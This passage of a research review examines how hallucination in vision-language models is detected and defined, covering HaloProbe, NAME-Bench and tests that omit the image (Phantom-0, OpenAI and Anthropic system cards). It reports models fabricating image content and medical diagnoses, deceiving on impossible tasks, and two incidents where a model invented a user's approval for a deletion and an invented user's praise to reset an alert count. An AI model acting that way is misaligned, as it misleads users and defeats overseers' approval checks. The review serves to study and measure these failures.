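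Repetition has a similar effect. Models pay more attention to the image when they first mention an object than when they mention it again, and they repeat correct objects more often than hallucinated ones. When Zohrabi and colleagues compared only first mentions at the same position, the difference in attention between correct and hallucinated objects largely disappeared.

Their detector, HaloProbe, handles the two kinds of evidence separately. One classifier estimates the probability *f* that an object is correct from detailed internal signals, including the attention of individual parts of the model. Its training data contain equal shares of correct and hallucinated objects at each position and repetition count, so it cannot succeed by learning that late words are suspicious. A second classifier estimates the probability *g* from position and repetition alone, using the natural mix of examples.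 HaloProbe combines them as

*p*(correct) = *fg* / (*fg* + (1 − *f*)(1 − *g*)).

Suppose the internal signals make "bicycle" slightly suspicious, with *f* = 0.4. If the word comes early and *g* is 0.9, the probability that it is correct is about 0.86. If it comes late and *g* is 0.5, the probability is 0.4.

HaloProbe had an accuracy of 90.0% and an AUROC of 93.5% on LLaVA-1.5-7B, but labelling every object as correct would already give an accuracy of about 84%. The reported precision and recall, which treat correct objects as the positive class, imply that HaloProbe caught only about 60% of the hallucinated objects. The best earlier detector in the comparison had an accuracy of 84.5% and an AUROC of 90.2%, but it was tested on a different sample of COCO images.

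The detector is still useful for editing captions. Zohrabi and colleagues had GPT-5 remove the objects that HaloProbe flagged in Qwen3-VL's captions. The share of captions with a hallucinated object fell from 24.8% to 12.2%, while the F1 for objects stayed at 74.6%, so the improvement did not come simply from mentioning fewer objects. The detector depended heavily on position and repetition. In tests on LLaVA-1.5, leaving out these two signals raised the average share of captions with a hallucination from 19.4% to 36.1%, whereas leaving out the detailed attention signals raised it only to 22.0%.

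The labels for both training and testing came from CHAIR, so HaloProbe may also have learned CHAIR's mistakes, such as counting objects that a caption names without saying they are present.

### What happens when the caption or image changes

A detector that depends on position could fail when a model describes things in an unusual order. Chen and colleagues examined this risk in several ways, mainly with LLaVA-1.5-13B.

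The first test compared deleting the sentences before an object word, which moved the word earlier in the answer, with replacing them with neutral text unrelated to the image. Most hidden-state and attention scores fell after the deletion, as if the object had become more credible. The change in position accounted for 93% of the fall for attention to the image, 98% for attention to earlier words, and 67% and 20% for the two detectors based on similarity to the image.

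They then replaced the photo with a blank grey image but kept the original caption and labels. A detector that uses the image should do no better than chance on this test. The detectors based on token probability, entropy and prediction from image patches did fall to chance or below. The performance of the two attention detectors hardly changed, even for the one that measures attention to the image. For some other models, a detector could be sensitive to both position and the image.

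Finally, they asked the model to describe the smallest and least obvious things first. Small objects are harder to recognise, so hallucinations came much earlier in the caption. Both attention detectors fell to near chance, below the detectors based on hidden states. The comparison used objects that appeared in both the new and the ordinary captions, so a change in the objects mentioned cannot explain the fall. The same prompt affected other models to different degrees. HaloProbe was not tested, but it learned its position estimates from ordinary captions and would probably need new ones for such a prompt.

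The study also separated hallucinations by their likely source, attributing an error to language if the model still predicted the same object word when a blank image replaced the photo. The hidden-state and attention detectors were clearly better than token probability and entropy at finding these errors, but had no consistent advantage on errors that depended on the image. These detectors may therefore catch a man added to a description because the text mentions a bench more easily than a shadow misidentified as a man.

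Combining detectors increased the area under the precision-recall curve, for which guessing would score 0.23 on this model. Position alone scored 0.51, and adding the two attention detectors raised this only to 0.53. Adding the similarity detectors then raised it to 0.61, prediction from image patches to 0.66, and token probability and entropy to 0.71. Token probability and entropy were the weakest detectors on their own, but they found some errors that the others missed.

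## What counts as a hallucination: the disputed cases

Whether CHAIR labels a word correctly depends on what counts as a hallucination. If a model adds a cat to its description of an empty bench, the cat is clearly a hallucination. Researchers disagree about whether it is also a hallucination to describe a bench as "for people to sit on", to say that someone rode there, or to mention a dog that appears only on a poster.

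### Naming an object without claiming it is there

A caption can name an object without claiming that it is in the picture. Hsu and colleagues call this a non-assertive mention, and they built NAME-Bench to find out how metrics and detectors treat it. They describe each mention by its usage (does the caption claim the object is there?) and its presence (is it there?). On their definition, only a claim about an absent object is a hallucination. They distinguish four kinds of non-assertive mention:

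| Kind | Example | What the phrase does |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | "a bench for people to sit on" | Explains what something in the scene is for |
| Depictive | "a poster of a horse" | Names what a picture, logo or text represents |
| Hedged | "possibly a remote control" | Offers the object as uncertain |
| Negation | "no cars are visible" | Denies that the object is there |

Counting only the objects that a caption describes as present changes the score of the earlier bench caption, "A bicycle stands beside a bench for people to sit on. A cat sleeps under the bench." CHAIR counts four objects, two of them absent from the image, for a score of 0.5. But the caption mentions people only to describe the bench's purpose, so only the bicycle, the bench and the cat count as assertions. One of these three is absent, so the rate by assertion is 1/3.

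A program can count every mention the same way each time, without deciding what a phrase means. The stock phrase "no people are visible" may also come from the same language prior that leads models to invent someone on the bench, so a researcher studying the prior might want to count it. But counting it as an error is a serious flaw, because the phrase is true of an empty bench. Hsu and colleagues point out that a developer could improve a model's score by making it hedge or deny less often, without changing how often it invents things. A model that stopped writing the phrase would score better but be less useful to someone who wants to know whether the bench is free.

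To build the benchmark, the team had five open models describe COCO images in up to 128 tokens. A program found words for the 80 COCO object categories. GPT-4o read each caption without the image and judged whether the caption claimed the object was present. The team used COCO's object labels to check whether it was. They discarded ambiguous cases and kept 25,497 mentions. Non-assertive mentions, which don't claim the object is present, are much more common in this set than in ordinary captions. Two annotators independently relabelled 250 of the mentions. They agreed with each other on 91.8% (a Cohen's kappa of 0.79) and with GPT-4o on 90.9% on average. Their agreement with GPT-4o on the type of non-assertive mention ranged from 82.6% for hedges to 98.9% for negations.

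CHAIR and THRONE both count about half of the non-assertive mentions as hallucinations. The ranges cover the five models:

| Kind | Counted by CHAIR | Counted by THRONE |
|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 49–59% | 55–62% |
| Depictive | 36–52% | 58–66% |
| Purpose | 34–38% | 29–62% |
| Negation | 30–68% | 0–14% |
| All four | 46–54% | 48–55% |

CHAIR ignores the wording around an object's name, so its figures mostly show how often the object was missing from the labels and the human captions. THRONE's language models recognize denials but often count a picture of a horse as a horse. The THRONE figures use a majority vote. Under its usual unanimous rule, THRONE leaves 61% of the newer models' non-assertive mentions unscored and still counts 46% of the rest as hallucinations. Replacing THRONE's small language models with Llama-3.1-8B lowered the majority-vote figure for the newer models only from 51%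 to 41%.

Detectors that read a model's internal signals make the same mistake. Hsu and colleagues set each detector to flag 10% of the correct claims about present objects. At that setting, trained detectors flagged 56% of non-assertive mentions on average, and training-free ones flagged 31%. The trained detectors did worst on hedges and depictions. A training-free detector that measures attention to the image flagged 97–100% of negations across the five models, perhaps because when a model writes that no cars are visible, the image has no cars to attend to.

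More varied training data reduce false alarms but can make detectors miss more real hallucinations. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, adding about 100 non-assertive examples cut the false-alarm rates of five trained detectors from 18–52% to 4–6%, and they caught almost as many real hallucinations as before. The four newer models needed five to ten times as much data, and the detectors then missed more hallucinations. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the share that one detector caught fell from 64% to 51%. A filter that reads only the text removed 62–69% of non-assertive mentions, but it also removed 2–4% of the newer models' real hallucinations. The researchers suggest that these models word non-assertive mentions and real hallucinations similarly.

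The distinction matters more as models improve. The hallucination rate fell from 28.2% for LLaVA-1.5-7B to 5.7–8.9% for the newer models, while the non-assertive share of all mentions rose from 1.3% to 4.2–5.0%. Non-assertive mentions therefore make up about 2% of the objects CHAIR counts as hallucinated in LLaVA-1.5's captions, but 28–37% in the newer models' captions.

The overall rate can hide the effect of the definition. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, these results imply that CHAIR would flag about 6.7% of all mentions, almost the same as the 6.6% of claims that Hsu and colleagues count as false. CHAIR includes non-assertive mentions but accepts objects that people named in their captions, and these differences nearly cancel out.

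NAME-Bench covers 80 types of object, one prompt and five open models, so the shares could differ for closed models or longer descriptions. It also excludes about 45% of the mentions that GPT-4o first labelled non-assertive. Most of these were compounds such as "hot dog", but some were valid cases that fit none of the four kinds, such as "a road where cars usually drive", and detectors often flagged those too.

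### Inferences from what is visible

Suppose a model writes "Someone rode here" about a photo of a bicycle by a bench. This is probably true, but the photo shows no rider, and the owner could have pushed the bicycle.

Some definitions would count the remark as a hallucination. *Evaluation and Analysis of Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) defines hallucination as information in a response that does not exist in the visual input. In their study of LLaVA-1.5's captions, Sun and colleagues classify unsupported inferences, including those about emotions and ongoing actions, as "contextual hallucination". *Visual Hallucination* (Rani, Rawte and colleagues, 2024) lists "contextual guessing" among eight types of hallucination, and *Defining and Quantifying Visual Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models* (Rawte, Mishra and colleagues) also uses that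 category.

The reason for being strict about inferences is that readers cannot tell them from observations when the model words both alike. An inference may also be based more on the model's prior than on the photo. In an example from *Unified Triplet-Level Hallucination Evaluation* (2024), LLaVA called a place busy simply because it recognised a train station with several people in it.

Taken literally, however, a ban on inference would rule out much ordinary description. A photo can show a raised foot, but "walking" is a conclusion about the moments before and after. Many useful questions, such as whether a shop is open or a seat is taken, also require inference. *LanP* (2025), a benchmark paper, makes the related argument that developers should stop language priors from overriding the image rather than simply weaken them, because the priors supply useful knowledge. Some scoring methods,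 such as that of Uppaal and colleagues, already exempt inferences.

Much of the disagreement is about whether a hallucination has to be *incorrect* or only *unsupported*. *Toward More Reliable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) defines "semantic hallucinations" as incorrect relationships, attributes or interpretations of visible content. Sun and colleagues count any unsupported inference as a hallucination. If the owner did ride to the bench, "Someone rode here" is correct, but an annotator could still call it unsupported.

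Annotators who have only the photo can't check how the bicycle got there, so they can only judge how strongly the photo supports the inference. A parked bicycle is fairly good evidence of a rider, while several people on a platform are weak evidence of a busy station. Annotators need a threshold for how much support is enough, and a benchmark that counts inferences should be published with examples from both sides of that threshold.

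### True facts that the image does not show

Background knowledge raises a different problem, because a statement may be known to be true even though the image does not show it. Wada and colleagues count only *incorrect* names of people and places as errors of fact. In their example, a model calls Steve Wozniak "Steve Jobs". ZINA should not have marked the correct name. Read literally, the definition from Wang, Zhou and colleagues would count even the correct name as a hallucination, since it is not in the visual input.

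Requiring a model to state only what is visible in an image seems too strict for everyday use. People photograph a building to find out what it is, and a description of its windows would be little help. But a researcher testing whether a model uses the image has good reason to exclude facts the model could state without it. A model can correctly write "Bananas are yellow" without using the image, so including many such statements in a score based on the share of true claims would make the model look better grounded than it is.

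The altered logos in Vo and colleagues' test are a harder case. Shown an Adidas logo with four stripes instead of three, a model writes, "The Adidas logo has three stripes." If the user asked how many stripes are in the image, this answer is wrong about the image and therefore a hallucination. If the user asked what the company's logo looks like, it is correct, though a careful model would mention the extra stripe. A judge therefore needs to see the question as well as the answer.

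### The image, its labels and the scene

In *Semantic-Spatial Agreement Verification for Mitigating Object Hallucination in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Ren, Gao and colleagues (2026) define an object hallucination as a claim that the input image does not support. They evaluate their method with POPE and CHAIR, which check outputs against labels. This is common, and with good reason, since labels are the same for every model and run, whereas a judge that looks at the image can misread it. Wada and colleagues argue that hallucinations cannot be reliably detected from the image alone and supply human-written captions as the reference.

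The drawback is that a correct report of an unlabelled object counts as an error. In the four newer models' captions, CHAIR counts as correct 26–36% of the claims that NAME-Bench labels as hallucinations, because people had named the objects in their own captions. Some of those people may have used a word loosely, but others probably saw something that the COCO annotators had missed. Accepting all of these objects would lower the hallucination rate of LLaVA-OneVision-2-8B from 5.7% to about 3.6%.

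Complete labels would still leave cases where "in the image" has more than one meaning:

- **Occluded objects.** If the bench hides everything but a wheel, "a bicycle" goes beyond the visible parts, yet few people would object. A ball that a model infers from a player's swing is more doubtful, since it may be outside the frame or already gone. Ren and colleagues include an object suggested by an action among their examples of hallucination.
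- **Reflected objects.** If a mirror shows the person taking the photo, "There is a person in the image" is true, and "Someone is standing in front of the camera" may be false.
- **Depicted objects.** "A poster of a dog" is accurate. "A dog by the wall" is misleading, but a label that simply says "dog" would make it correct.

A label set could handle these cases by recording whether an object appears and how. A scorer could then accept "a poster of a dog" and reject "a dog by the wall". A benchmark can also leave out claims whose category is unclear, as Ren and colleagues did with 38 of 1,569 object claims in one comparison.

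An answer about a damaged document can be true even when the image no longer shows it. *Perceptual Hallucination in Vision–Language Models*, by Hwang, Heo and colleagues, defines perceptual hallucination as presenting information as if perceived when the visual evidence is absent or damaged. Its benchmark, DocHallu, contains 2,671 pairs of original and damaged images. Suppose a stain covers the total on a receipt, the listed items add up to £42, and the model writes "The total reads £42." That may match the original receipt, but the model could not have read the total from the damaged image.

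Someone paying the bill needs the total from the original receipt, but a test of visual grounding should judge the answer against the stained one, because otherwise a lucky guess gets the same credit as reading the total. "The total is hidden, but the items add up to £42" is a better answer because it serves both purposes. A benchmark could reward it by giving one score for the correct total and another for acknowledging that the total is unreadable.

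### Hedges and omissions

NAME-Bench does not count "there may be a cat on the sofa" as a claim. The opposing view is that a hedge is a weak claim, and that exempting it would let a model write "possibly" before every object and never be wrong. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that this is a matter of convention. They retrained their detectors with hedges labelled as claims and found that, before any non-assertive examples were added, the detectors still flagged 29–58% of the other non-assertive mentions on the newer models. Their main finding therefore doesn't depend on how hedges are labelled.

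Their data also suggest that hedges carry information. CHAIR counts hedged and plain mentions alike, and its figures show that 49–54% of the objects the newer models hedged about were in neither the labels nor the human captions, compared with fewer than one in ten of the objects they mentioned without a hedge. "Possibly a cat" is thus a useful warning, and penalising it like "a cat" would give developers a reason to remove it. Reporting how many objects a model hedges about, and how many of those are absent, would make it easy to spot a model that hedged about everything to avoid the penalty.

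Sun and colleagues note that leaving out a visible object could count as a form of hallucination. The usual argument against counting it is that an omission contains no statement to check, and every description leaves something out. Counting omissions would also make the term less precise. But if they are ignored altogether, methods that delete too much get better scores than they should. Ren and colleagues' method lowered the share of descriptions with a hallucinated object from 49.4% to 32.8%. To do this it rejected 464 object claims, although only 373 of the 1,531 clear-cut claims were hallucinations, so it must have removed correct ones too. Recall, which they also report, is the right measure of that loss.

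A model that writes "No cars are visible" when a car is approaching has made a false statement about the image, not just left the car out. CHAIR would count "cars" as correct because there is a car, and NAME-Bench would label the mention non-assertive, so neither would record an error. It is unclear how often models make such false denials. CHAIR counted no hallucination in 32–70% of the negations in NAME-Bench, depending on the model, which suggests that the labels or human captions contained the object. Some of those denials may be false, but a phrase like "no other cars" would be true beside a single parked car. A benchmark that exempts negations from its object count should check separately whether they are true.

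### Questions with a false premise

Suppose a user asks "What colour is the cat under the bench?" about an image with no cat, and the model answers "White". It is disputed whether the model has hallucinated a cat, because the user's question already assumed there was one.

*Towards a Systematic Evaluation of Hallucinations in Large-Vision Language Models* (Seth, Manocha and Agarwal, 2024) treats such answers as hallucinations. Its benchmark, HALLUCINOGEN, asks models to locate or reason about particular objects, so a model first has to check that the object is there. All eleven models tested, including versions of Llama and Gemini, remained susceptible to hallucination. The case for this view is that "White" makes sense only if there is a cat, so the answer commits the model to there being a cat as surely as a caption would.

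The argument against counting this as a hallucination is that the user, not the model, introduced the cat. The model may have correctly perceived an empty space and gone along with the user, just as people often answer a question without challenging its wording. DO-Bench found that added pressure from the prompt increased errors even when the image stayed the same. Going along with a prompt needs a different remedy from misperceiving the image, and a single rate that also included unprompted inventions would hide that difference.

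An answer that accepts a question's false premise about a supplied image is a hallucination because it is false about that image, but a benchmark should report such answers separately. The benchmark should also include questions with true premises, because otherwise a model that rejects every premise would get a perfect score.

A question's premise can be true even though the photo doesn't show it. For example, a blind person might photograph a milk carton and ask for its expiry date when the date is outside the frame. Agarwal and Mowar (2024), in *Shifted Reality*, studied how GPT-4V responded to questions from blind people whose photos were blurry or showed only part of the subject. They warn that the model, influenced by language priors, may give harmful or misinformed answers. In the carton example, the question makes no false claim about the carton, so the model should say that the photo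 doesn't show the date and, ideally, which way to turn the carton.

### Whom the definition serves

Someone who cannot see a photo of an empty bench may have no easy way to check the claim "A man is sitting there," which a sighted person can reject at a glance. *"This Is My Fault", Really?*, a 2025 study by Tang, Fang and colleagues, examines how blind and low-vision people perceive hallucination in vision-language models. Ren and colleagues cite it when warning that missing an obstacle or inventing safety equipment could lead to unsafe actions. Their warning covers both omissions and inventions, but most hallucination rates do not.

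Blind and low-vision software professionals interviewed for *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025) found it taxing to detect hallucinations with a screen reader, and sometimes impossible in descriptions of technical visuals. One participant said blind people were "probably least able to tell" when a model hallucinates. *It's trained by non-disabled people* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which blind and low-vision people used a prototype to identify packaged food. They noticed only half of its errors, even after repeated attempts, possibly because the packages were similar in shape and size.

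The participants in *Sighted by Default* (2025) wanted models to disclose uncertainty instead of hallucinating confidently. One warned against an AI that "supplements the parts it can't see" without notice. This supports a strict rule for inferences that a model presents as observations and a lenient one for hedges. It does not support a demand for complete descriptions, since another participant called exhaustive narration useless if it does not match the user's needs. For these users, the omissions that matter are those that bear on what they are trying to do. (These are interviews with small groups, so they show what some people need but not how common each need is.)

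A plain count also gives every error the same weight. Ren and colleagues give the example of a visually impaired person who relies on an assistant to tell two similar-looking medicines apart. If the assistant confuses them, it could cause a medication error, but the mistake adds no more to a typical hallucination rate than getting the colour of a bicycle wrong.

One response is to score hallucinations by severity. In *Visual Multi-Agent System* (2025), a judge model rates them from 0 to 100 by how much they affect the answer or its reasoning, with 21–40 for clear but localised errors. One wrong medicine name in a long, otherwise accurate description of a shelf might well score in that range. A scale that reflected harm would need to include what the person planned to do with the answer, which the photo does not show.

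### One description, several rates

To see the effect of these choices, suppose a model describes the bench photo like this: "A bicycle stands beside a bench for people to sit on. Its owner rode here. A poster of a dog hangs on the wall. There is a white cat under the bench."

The description names five objects from the COCO categories: a bicycle, a bench, people, a dog and a cat. It also makes eight claims: there is a bench, there is a bicycle, the bicycle is beside the bench, the owner rode here, a poster of a dog hangs on the wall, there is a cat, the cat is white, and the cat is under the bench.

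| What the benchmark counts | Errors | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions with any hallucination | 1 of 1 | 100% |
| Every object mentioned, if the labels omit the printed dog | 3 of 5 | 60% |
| Every object mentioned, if the labels include the printed dog | 2 of 5 | 40% |
| Only objects that the text claims are there | 1 of 3 | 33% |
| Every claim, with the inference as an error | 4 of 8 | 50% |
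| Every claim, with the inference accepted | 3 of 8 | 38% |
| The same, leaving out details of the nonexistent cat | 1 of 6 | 17% |

The last row follows a rule in *HalLoc* (2025), a dataset for locating hallucinated words. The rule counts a nonexistent object as one error and excludes its attributes and relations, so an invented cat isn't counted three times, for itself, its colour and its position. But a model that describes these details at length misleads the reader more than one that mentions the cat in passing, and the rule counts one error for both.

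Annotation instructions can also change a hallucination count. In *Beyond Seeing* (2026), the template for checking answers that involve complex reasoning limits the annotator to tagging at most three hallucinated sentences, so an answer with six false sentences could get the same count as one with three.

A benchmark's score can be interpreted only if the benchmark defines its numerator and denominator, which may count mentions, claims or whole responses. The benchmark also has to state whether it checks responses against the image, a set of labels or human captions, and how it treats objects that are occluded, reflected or shown in a picture within the image. It should give examples of its rules for hedges, negations, inferences and background facts, because a phrase like "not supported by the image" is too vague. Readers also need the prompt, the length limit, the share of cases the benchmark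 discarded as ambiguous, and a separate figure for omissions.

Two benchmarks may follow different rules for good reasons. Publishing the individual judgments lets other researchers recount them under their own rules. Hsu and colleagues released theirs, so someone who regards hedges such as "possibly a cat" as claims can reclassify them and recalculate the rate.

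## Describing images that were never supplied

The rules for counting hallucinations assume that there is an image to check. If a user forgets to attach the photo of the bench, there is nothing to compare with "A man is sitting on the bench", but it is easy to check whether the model's answer points out that the photo is missing. The basic test is to ask about an image without attaching one. A good answer would be "I don't see a photo. Could you attach it again?"

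Images can also go missing outside tests, such as when an upload fails or a program forwards a user's question without the picture. Asadi and colleagues warn that a model may then describe an invented image with no sign of an error, and that the description can pass into later reports and clinical decisions.

### Phantom-0

The Phantom-0 benchmark has 200 open-ended questions, ten in each of 20 categories that range from chest X-rays and birds to newspapers, circuit diagrams and paintings. One question is "What is the license plate number shown?" Some questions, such as what phase the moon is in, made sense without a picture, so the researchers added "Answer based on the image" to those. The models received no other instructions and no hint that the image was missing.

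The test covered leading models of late 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Averaged over the categories, they confidently described nonexistent images more than 60% of the time. Some new versions did so more often than the versions they replaced. (With 200 questions, a rate near 60% has a margin of error of about seven points either way, and ten questions are too few for a reliable rate in any one category.)

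The descriptions were often very specific. Gemini 3 Pro read out a Texas licence plate and counted exactly 98 people in a crowd. When asked to identify the tissue on a microscope slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle, both in textbook detail. Gemini 3 Pro reported that a newspaper was in Spanish and named its mastheads, but with less thinking time it reported that the newspaper was in Chinese and quoted a few phrases.

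### How a mirage is scored

GPT-5 served as the judge model. It read each response without the question and decided whether the response mentioned a missing image or showed any uncertainty. The score is

mirage rate = 100% − share of responses that mention a missing image or express uncertainty.

The rule misses hedged fabrications. It would count "A man is sitting on the bench" as a mirage, but not "No photo came through" or "It looks like a man, though I'm not sure," even though the last answer implies that the model has seen a bench.

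The formula can also overcount mirages. A reply such as "I can't give medical advice" neither mentions an image nor expresses uncertainty about one, so the formula counts it as a mirage even though it describes nothing. Such refusals are probably uncommon on Phantom-0, where most questions ask the model to identify something harmless.

### Prompts that imply an image

The mirage rate depends heavily on what else is in the prompt. Asadi and colleagues repeated the test but told the models to base their statements on the visual evidence, a kind of instruction common in evaluations. The rate rose, reaching 90–100% of the questions for most models.

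Adding the line "Number of attachments: 1" had a similar effect. The researchers had noticed that models said an image was missing more often in chat apps than through developer interfaces, and they inferred that the apps have some extra safeguard. With the attachment line in the prompt, the apps did about as badly as the developer interfaces.

It seems fair to blame a model for believing a prompt that falsely reports an attachment, because a person given the same message would look for the attachment and find none. The prompt is also realistic, since software may automatically add the statement that an image is attached even when the upload has failed. The 90–100% figure applies to developers whose instructions always refer to an image. The lower figure is closer to what happens when a program sends only the question. Neither figure measures how often people encounter mirages in practice,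 which also depends on how often images go missing.

### Invented diagnoses

In a separate test, Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe a medical image and give a final diagnosis. They used five versions of the prompt, for a skin mole, an electrocardiogram (ECG), a brain MRI, a chest X-ray and a pathology slide. In each version they told the model that there was one attachment, but they attached nothing. They ran each version 200 times with different random seeds, and grouped refusals, empty responses and admissions that the image was missing as "No diagnosis found".

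That group and "Normal" were among the most common outcomes, but diseases together were considerably more common. The diseases included melanoma, carcinoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. Someone whose photo of a mole failed to upload could therefore receive a diagnosis of skin cancer.

The researchers call the answers "pathology-biased". Part of this bias may come from writing about medical images, because textbooks and case reports concentrate on abnormal ECGs even though most people's are unremarkable. A model that continues text in a typical way would therefore lean towards disease. The prompt's wording may add to this, since a request for a "final diagnosis" implies that there is something to diagnose. Asking "Is this ECG normal?" under the same conditions would help show how much the wording matters. The result also comes from a single model and a prompt that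 was misleading about the attachment.

A model biased towards normal findings would also be unsafe. When asked to interpret a chest X-ray on Phantom-0, GPT-5 wrote a full radiology report that found no acute abnormality. False alarms cause fear and unnecessary tests, but a false all-clear could lead someone to ignore a real illness.

One way to catch such answers is to ask the same question with and without the image. If the answers barely change, the model is probably not using the image. Asadi and colleagues report that a system built on this idea, which also rephrased the questions, reduced the mirage rate for a group of heart-imaging models to zero without loss of diagnostic accuracy. The individual models still produced mirages, but the system caught them. A simpler safeguard against missing images is to have the software check for an attachment before it calls the model.

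### OpenAI's missing charts

OpenAI has run a similar test by removing the images from CharXiv, the benchmark of questions about charts. In the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report that accompanied the model, 87% of responses from o3, an earlier reasoning model, counted as deceptive, compared with 9% for the reasoning version of GPT-5.

OpenAI had trained GPT-5 for this situation by giving it tasks that were impossible or lacked something essential, including questions about an unavailable image, and rewarding it for admitting that it could not complete them. The low rate shows that the training worked on requests similar to those tasks, but it is weaker evidence about other kinds of missing information. On AbstentionBench, a broader test of whether models decline questions they cannot answer, GPT-5 recognised 53% of the cases where it should have declined, only a little better than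 o3's 44%.

Four months later, OpenAI reported separate results for prompts with strict output requirements, such as "Only output an integer", and prompts with lenient ones. The figures are the share of questions on which the model attempted an answer:

| Output requirements | GPT-5.1 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 34.3% | 88.8% |
| Lenient | 34.1% | 54% |

OpenAI blames strict formats for part of GPT-5.2's worse result. The rate also rose by about 20 points under lenient requirements, so strict formats cannot explain the whole increase. They made almost no difference to GPT-5.1.

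In the same comparison, the rate of deception in ordinary ChatGPT traffic fell from 7.7% to 1.6%. A model can evidently become less deceptive in typical conversations while getting worse at detecting missing charts, which may be rare in that traffic.

Some of the apparent rise from 9% for GPT-5 to 34% for GPT-5.1 could come from a change in the measure. OpenAI described the earlier figure as the share of responses classified as deceptive, and the later test as measuring whether the model attempts an answer. A response such as "There is no chart, but I'd guess 7" would be an attempt to answer but would not be deceptive.

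### Is a bare number fabrication or obedience?

Suppose a prompt reads "How many bars are in this chart? Only output an integer", there is no chart, and the model answers "7".

This behaviour is arguably obedience, because mentioning the missing chart would break an explicit instruction. The answer may go to a program that accepts only integers, or the user might even want a guess. GPT-5.2 attempted an answer 35 percentage points more often under strict requirements than under lenient ones, so the format seems to have led it to answer many questions it would otherwise have declined. OpenAI describes a conflict between following instructions and abstaining, in which the model prioritised the instructions, and lists how strictly to prioritise them among the unresolved trade-offs.

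On the other hand, the user asked for the number of bars in a particular chart, and will take "7" to be that number. Whoever wrote the format instruction presumably expected a chart and wanted its value in a convenient form, not an invented value. Breaking the format is also usually less harmful. If a program fails because it received a sentence, someone will investigate, whereas a made-up 7 can sit in a spreadsheet unnoticed. GPT-5.1 declined about two-thirds of the questions under either kind of requirement, so a strict format does not force a model to answer.

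The second argument is stronger, so the "7" is a fabrication, and the strict format matters mainly for the remedy. If the format is to blame, developers can train models to break it when evidence is missing, and users can write prompts that let the model report the problem, such as "Output an integer, or NONE if there is no chart." A benchmark that used this wording would measure the model's tendency to invent an answer without also measuring how it ranks conflicting instructions. Of OpenAI's figures, the 54% under lenient requirements is the closest to such a measurement.

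Obedience to the prompt's format may explain some results on multiple-choice benchmarks. When Asadi and colleagues removed the images from several of these benchmarks to see how many answers models still got right, they kept prompts that required the model to select exactly one option. Obedience to a format is not a good explanation for the mirages on Phantom-0, because its open-ended questions don't require a particular form of answer.

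### Anthropic's tests for missing inputs

Anthropic uses the term "input hallucination" for cases where a model makes things up about its own environment, such as a tool that it does not have. It treats this separately from factual hallucination, which concerns the outside world. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April, describes two sets of 500 prompts:

- **Missing tools.** The user asks the model to run code, read a file or query a database, but no such tool is connected.
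- **Missing context.** The prompt has an unfilled placeholder, names an attachment that is absent, or refers to an earlier conversation that never took place.

In both sets, the model should report what is missing. Mythos Preview had the lowest hallucination rate of the Claude models tested on each set. Earlier models often wrote a fake tool call and a fake result, as if a program had run. Mythos Preview consistently explained that it lacked the tool and offered an alternative, such as a command the user could run.

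Anthropic points out that the comparison with Claude Opus 4.6 is unfair because it had selected prompts on which Opus 4.6 tended to hallucinate. A new model could do better simply because nobody had chosen the prompts for that model's weaknesses.

It is also unclear whether the test includes prompts with missing images. One set of prompts involves missing tools instead. The other includes missing attachments, but Anthropic does not specify whether any were meant to be pictures. A model that asks for a missing document might still describe a missing photo, so the result cannot replace a test of missing images.

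By September, Anthropic was measuring input hallucination differently. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, reports it as one of several dozen scores in an automated audit. The section on honesty and hallucinations has no dedicated test of it. In about 4,100 audit sessions, one model invents a scenario and tries to provoke bad behaviour, and another model judges the results. The score covers inventing or materially misrepresenting "files, tool outputs, or past user turns". A file could be an image, but the definition does not mention images. The score also does not separate misreading a real input from inventing one.

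Mythos 5.1 hallucinated inputs significantly less than earlier models in this audit. It is harder to tell how often it does so, because the judge scores nearly every session for nearly every kind of behaviour, even when that behaviour is unlikely to arise. A low average may therefore partly reflect a lack of opportunities. Anthropic says the scores are useful mainly for comparing models.

While monitoring its internal use, Anthropic found two incidents in which Fable 5.1 presented invented content as something it had received. This is the same failure as in a mirage, although no image was involved. In one incident, a deletion required the user's explicit approval, and the model invented a quotation in which the user gave it. In the other, the model was counting alerts that no human had answered. It claimed that a user, whose name it had made up, had congratulated it, and it reset the count.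 Anthropic found behaviour of these kinds in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions.

### Newer models

OpenAI's more recent cards put less emphasis on missing images. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) has no missing-chart test among its safety evaluations. To measure deception, OpenAI took a representative sample of conversations with GPT-5.2 Thinking, had the new model regenerate the last reply, and labelled the results automatically. This method better reflects what most users will encounter, but a rare event such as a failed upload would hardly affect the results. OpenAI also found that on health questions GPT-5.4 asked for context much less than GPT-5.2 did and was weaker when information might be missing, which is a warning sign.

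The deception tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) cover misleading reports about coding work and a broken search tool, but not missing images. At maximum reasoning, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed to acknowledge the broken search tool ten times as often as Astra did. That is a large improvement on a related problem, but a broken tool may be easier to notice than a missing image.

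Newer models can also do worse on such problems. The deception rate on coding tasks that OpenAI designed to be impossible rose from 17.6% for GPT-5.1 Thinking to 25.6% for GPT-5.2 Thinking, though OpenAI considers some of these failures arguably benign.

Anthropic's September results predate its newest model. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) lists vision among the areas of improvement. Better vision should help a model interpret photos, but it won't necessarily help the model notice when no photo was supplied.

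For Google's Gemini models, the figures given here come from Asadi and colleagues' tests and not from Google.

### Why the rates cannot be compared across laboratories

Asadi and colleagues found that models including GPT-5 described missing images more than 60% of the time, but OpenAI reports a figure of 9% for GPT-5's reasoning version. Both figures can be correct, because the two tests cover different images and count different things. OpenAI asked only about charts, and it had trained the model on requests with missing images. Asadi and colleagues' test, Phantom-0, covers 20 kinds of image, and they ran some models with reasoning reduced or turned off.

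To see how much the scoring rule matters on its own, suppose a model answers "Who is sitting on the bench?" 100 times without a photo. These counts are invented:

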